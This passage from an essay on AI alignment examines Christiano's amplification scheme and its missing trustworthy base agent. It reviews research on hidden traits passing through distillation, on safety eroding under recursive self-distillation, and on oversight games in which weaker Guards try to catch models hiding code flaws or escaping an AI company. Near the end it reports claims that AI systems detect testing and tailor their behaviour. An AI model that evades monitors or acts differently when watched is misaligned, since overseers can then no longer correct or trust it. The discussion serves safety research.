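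The effect may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original network. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 13% with no prompt, not far above the 9% before training.

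Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise in a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, where traits did pass to the student when the whole network was trained. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models with different starting weights, but Tang and colleagues found some, though much weaker, even between models of different sizes and architectures. Among students that picked up the trait more strongly than every control, the median increase in the probability of the target animal was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed. Building each new agent from a different base model should therefore reduce the transfer of hidden traits but not eliminate it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*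 (2026) proposes a way to find and block such traits without knowing in advance what they are, which is the kind of tool H would need.

An experiment by Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (October 2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, is more troubling for the induction, because its teacher starts out safe. The model initially refused or safely answered all 20 harmful requests in the experiment. In the main version, they added a harmless cue to each request, such as the word "Excellent", recorded the model's response, and then trained it to respond the same way without the cue. The updated model became the teacher for the next step.

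After many such steps, compliance with harmful requests on a separate benchmark rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. The cue "Do not help with my request" caused no such rise, but a simulated user who praised the early refusals raised Qwen3's rate to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not have this effect, though the researchers found particular ones that did. The damage was worse in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 32 billion parameters.

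The researchers suspect that the cue slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's safety training has its effect, and that repetition magnifies the change. This is the sort of accumulating error that Christiano's critics feared. But the experiment had no human overseer, and the cue did not make the teacher more capable, so the experiment tested repeated distillation without real amplification. The researchers also chose the stage of training at which misalignment scores were highest. A model that explains how to build a weapon because someone asked has lost a safeguard, but it isn't necessarily optimizing for anything bad.

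A simple test between rounds would have caught this drift if someone had taken the time to run it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, though Anthropic itself had adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

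### When the overseer is weaker

Christiano expected amplification to make the overseer smarter than the agent in training. In a discussion below Yudkowsky's post, he added that even without amplification, the overseer need not be much less smart than the agent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well a chain of weaker overseers would do.

Researchers had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In one, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Then they calculated what would happen in a chain where each Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which becomes the next Guard, and every step has to succeed.

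When the final model was 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the best chain succeeded 9.4% of the time in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% in the hidden-flaw game and 13.5% in the party game Mafia. In debate, where the Guard judges between two arguing models, it succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Their formula also shows that splitting an increase in ability into smaller steps helps when overseeing is easier than evading oversight, and otherwise adds chances to fail. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability are evenly matched, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. A single 400-point jump then succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two 200-point jumps succeed 24% of the time each, so both succeed 5.8% of the time. If the game instead gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one 400-point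 jump succeeds 50% of the time and two 200-point jumps both succeed 58% of the time.

These figures are not estimates of how Christiano's scheme would perform. Engels and colleagues calculated the chains from single games and treated the steps as independent. They also told every Houdini to misbehave, whereas the induction is supposed to stop malign successors from arising. Most importantly, their Guards did not have thousands of copies of a trusted agent to help them, and the researchers did not test how much difference that would make.

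## The objection's place in the dispute between Christiano and MIRI

Christiano and MIRI agree about many of these difficulties but disagree about whether they would make the scheme fail. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, traced the disagreement to a long-running dispute over which kind of AI to try to align.

### Messy and principled AI

Taylor calls AI "messy" if it comes from a search such as gradient descent, which can find a system that works without showing why it works. "Principled" AI would follow from a theory of reasoning, much as good statistical methods follow from probability theory. Christiano wants to align messy AI. MIRI favoured agent foundations, the study of idealized agents with the aim of understanding reasoning well enough to design an aligned AI. Taylor used "MIRI" as shorthand for the views of three of its researchers, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein.

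Christiano and MIRI agreed that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, and that by default it would seek resources and deceive its operators.

Taylor listed 18 intuitions behind the two positions. One of MIRI's is that designers should be able to say why their AI acts as it does. Her example is minimax, an algorithm a chess program can use to choose the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest replies. A person can follow the same steps to see why the program chose its move. Researchers could build an AI that acts for reasons they understand if they had an equally clear account of reasoning in general. Otherwise, they need some other explanation of why the AI is aligned, which people who share this intuition find hard to imagine.

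By this standard, the lack of a first benign agent is fatal to the scheme. A₀ is trained by gradient descent, so its designers know how it behaved in training but not why. Later rounds can't supply the explanation, because each depends on the previous agent being benign. The scheme would still rest on that unexplained assumption when its agents were far more capable than people.

Christiano's intuition, by contrast, is that safety researchers are unlikely to invent a separate kind of AI that outperforms everyone else's, because they are only a small share of AI researchers. He would rather take whatever AI works and build an aligned version that works for the same reason. For example, if gradient descent produced a capable system by optimizing a measure of competence, it should produce the aligned version by optimizing a measure of both competence and alignment. If this proves impossible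 for some method, he expects that clearly demonstrating the impossibility would help persuade developers to treat the method with care.

Christiano also thinks a little human oversight can achieve a lot. The overseer checks only a small sample of the agent's decisions, as in his cost estimate for ALBA, so a person can spend a day on a decision that took the agent a second. With bootstrapping, earlier agents also help the overseer. Taylor noted that nobody had yet found a fundamental obstruction to solving any of ALBA's subproblems.

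But a small random sample would almost certainly miss a single disastrous decision, so the learning has to be robust. Taylor pointed to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a system must either answer accurately or output "I don't know". She called it a clean but impractical demonstration of the idea.

Someone with Christiano's intuitions would see finding the first benign agent as one more subproblem. Developers need reliable learning whatever they build, and A₀ can be modest because later rounds multiply its help. This is a good reason to keep looking for a benign A₀, but multiplying A₀'s help doesn't make one easier to find.

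One participant in the discussion of Taylor's account thought that both sides would need a mathematical theory of what an aligned AI is, and asked Christiano whether he could imagine a safe system without one. Christiano said he could, and gave the example of a system that people expect to be intelligent only to the extent that it imitates an intelligent human. He thought this system could seem unproblematic without any new theory if it imitated the right human, though he did not yet see how to build it. The participant replied that such a system would be only human-level, and that heuristic learning might subtly distort the human's values. Christiano's example is more or less A₀, so he still needed a reason to believe that a trained imitator would only imitate.

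Taylor came to agree that "messy or principled" was a false choice. She guessed instead that the two sides disagreed over whether to align the algorithms AI developers already use or to invent new ones.

Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He thought aligned AIs were almost certainly possible but would be more complex than unaligned ones, and so more expensive to design, maintain and secure. If so, Christiano might search for a fundamental obstruction and find none, even though the project was hopeless in practice. Christiano replied that he found both 1,000% and 0.1% quite plausible as the extra cost of running an aligned system.

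### Taylor's assessment of ALBA

Taylor returned to ALBA later in 2017, after leaving MIRI, in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*. She agreed with many of Christiano's intuitions and liked that he was "going for the throat" by attempting the whole alignment problem. She expected corrigibility to become an important tool, and said ALBA had significantly improved her understanding of alignment. But she thought it was seriously incomplete and hard to develop further.

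Taylor began with what she called a caricature of Christiano's strategy, in which badly motivated people find an effective way to gain power and well-motivated people copy the method while keeping their own aims. This assumes that some powerful people are already well motivated. Taylor thought it somewhat likely that nobody yet qualifies, because people are so confused about the underlying philosophy, and she added that gaining power can corrupt them. Her worry resembles the missing base case, with people in place of AIs. Christiano mostly accepted her description of his position, but denied assuming that powerful actors cannot coordinate.

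Her first criticism was that ALBA can align only systems that work by learning. Feedback can teach a system to recognize objects, but it can't fully explain how people do philosophy, because whoever gives the feedback needs some way of judging the arguments. ALBA would also offer no aligned equivalent of a powerful AI that someone might build by copying the organization of the human brain, evolving agents in one large simulated world, or working from a better theory of reasoning.

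Christiano answered that learning was already the dominant part of powerful AI, which made it both more urgent and easier to study. He also thought it posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques. When he tried to analyse evolution or brain-inspired designs, he got stuck on the learning part. He told Wei Dai that adding search or planning to ALBA would be fairly straightforward, and that the main obstacle was security amplification.

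Taylor also thought ALBA was too hard to analyse formally. To prove that amplification works, researchers would need a model of H as a reasoner with limited computing power, and evidence that real people fit the model. They would need similar models for informed oversight and for red teams, which search for inputs that make an agent misbehave. She suspected that much of the difficulty arose because ALBA aligns systems that learn but relies on a human who deliberates, and nobody has a good theory of deliberation.

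Christiano was more hopeful. He thought researchers could analyse all three parts using ideas such as optimization power, without a detailed model of limited reasoners. He wanted an argument for amplification based on plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence for them, and did not expect a fully formal one.

Taylor's remaining complaint was that ALBA rested on plausibility arguments. It is plausible that amplification, informed oversight and red teams will each work, but that doesn't tell a researcher what to do next. A hunch is useful in a puzzle game because the player can search for a solution and find out whether the hunch was right, but she didn't think alignment was like that. The case for a benign A₀ has the same weakness. Christiano admitted that the current arguments were weak, but he had strong intuitions that the approach was workable and expected to change it many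 times. He thought he would either succeed or learn something substantial from the failure.

### Toasters and SAT solvers

In the comments on Taylor's post, Wei Dai and Christiano discussed whether anyone can justifiably trust a reasoning process when one of its parts is opaque.

Wei Dai could think of two grounds for confidence in an AI's reasoning. Researchers might come to understand good reasoning, from the philosophy down to the algorithm. Failing that, they might define good reasoning as whatever a group of people would conclude in an ideally safe and supportive setting, and show that the AI's conclusions are similar enough. He thought the first was impossible with a machine-learned imitation of a human, because the imitation is opaque. He also doubted that anyone could gather enough evidence for the second, especially in philosophy, where nobody can observe what ideal deliberation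 would eventually produce.

Christiano thought this was asking too much. In his view, an aligned AI only has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer. He therefore hoped to show that a process could become smarter without introducing optimization for anything bad.

Christiano then asked Wei Dai to consider a toaster. An engineer less capable than Christiano in every respect designs and builds it while Christiano watches for tricks, and Christiano checks that it makes toast. He has no philosophical or mathematical understanding of how the engineer arrived at the design. Surely he can still reasonably use the toaster, even though what he eats might slightly affect his later thinking. Christiano asked the same about a relativity textbook and a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true.

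Wei Dai replied that a good reasoner could use the SAT solver for some purposes because the reasoner can check the answers. Christiano didn't think checking was enough if the solver might be hostile, and said that solutions from an arbitrarily powerful adversary "don't seem safe for anything". A formula can have many correct solutions, and an adversary could pick the most harmful one. Wei Dai suggested that it would at least be safe to use such a solver to break encryption.

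He attributed people's trust in toasters and textbooks to experience. Plenty of people have used both without their thinking going permanently wrong, and a reader with enough time could in principle work out relativity on their own. But this experience comes from a world without superintelligent AIs. A textbook might contain a subtle mistake that is harmless today because nobody can exploit it.

The toaster is a good counterexample to the idea that people should trust only things they have a theory of, but it is a less convincing comparison for A₀. Christiano can follow what a less capable engineer is doing, but H can't follow gradient descent through billions of small adjustments. Also, nobody suspects a toaster of having its own aims. The comparison works better in later rounds, when the overseer is supposed to be smart enough to understand the agent in training, but those rounds depend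 on A₀.

### The dispute since 2019

By August 2019 the two sides were little closer to agreeing. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano summed up MIRI's reaction to amplification as "why would that agent be aligned?" He agreed that amplification leaves something to establish, but he didn't accept MIRI's view that it only moves a deep core difficulty elsewhere, because he wasn't convinced that there was one. In his experience, people fail to solve many technical problems in the first few attempts, then solve them after ten years of effort.

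The two sides also disagreed about how much of the problem today's researchers have to solve. MIRI tended to include the risk that an aligned AI would build a dangerous successor. Christiano treated that risk mainly as the AI's problem, since the AI would be smarter than its designers and know more. He wanted to leave the next generation, which he expected to be mostly AIs, at least as well placed as people are now. This leaves human researchers with less of the work of aligning each successor, but only if the first AIs to take it over are trustworthy.

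MIRI often supports its view by citing the mismatch between human goals and what evolution selected for. Christiano prefers to compare training to animal breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought people might well manage to breed a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than humans. The animal could then help them breed a slightly smarter one. As Christiano understood it, MIRI's answer was that such an animal would not stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence or situation.

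The analogy came up again in a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A MIRI staff member, offering a personal view, argued that selection controls only the traits that someone is checking. Tigers, for example, are bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against a colour that humans find conspicuous. The staff member thought training might leave similar surprises in an AI, and that AIs could vary in many more ways than dogs do. A critic replied that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their data, so they can't vary in every way that goes untested. The critic still considered the danger severe, but attributed it to developers' inability to choose the right training data.

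Some people have moved towards Christiano's position because of language models. One alignment researcher, discussing OpenAI's o1 model, said that progress in language models favoured Christiano's side in some of his debates with Yudkowsky. The researcher had not expected it to be so easy to build a system that understands and cares about requests as well as GPT-4 does. But the researcher also thought that at GPT-4's level there is no clear difference between caring about something and merely modelling it, and that instilling real values gets harder as an agent gets cleverer. evhub (2025) takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic. evhub considers most current models pretty well aligned, and would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those of a median human, but remains very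 worried about future models.

Christiano's general approach has also become more or less the standard way of thinking in the field, according to *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026). The approach, which Christiano argued for in 2016, is to work on AI that involves no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence.

MIRI's researchers have not softened their position. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current understanding or methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response. In an August 2026 debate recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. His opponent, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, strongly disagreed.

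Christiano has become much more worried about the near future. In 2019 he guessed that alignment failures made the future about 10% worse in expectation. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano wants developers to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment catch up.

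Christiano's position is now closer to MIRI's on the danger of continuing at full speed, but he still sees more ways to avoid a bad outcome. As Patel summarizes his view, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes that AIs will find the solution while they are rapidly improving one another, but people would have to be able to trust the AIs doing that work. In a lecture in Toronto the same month, Christiano said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).
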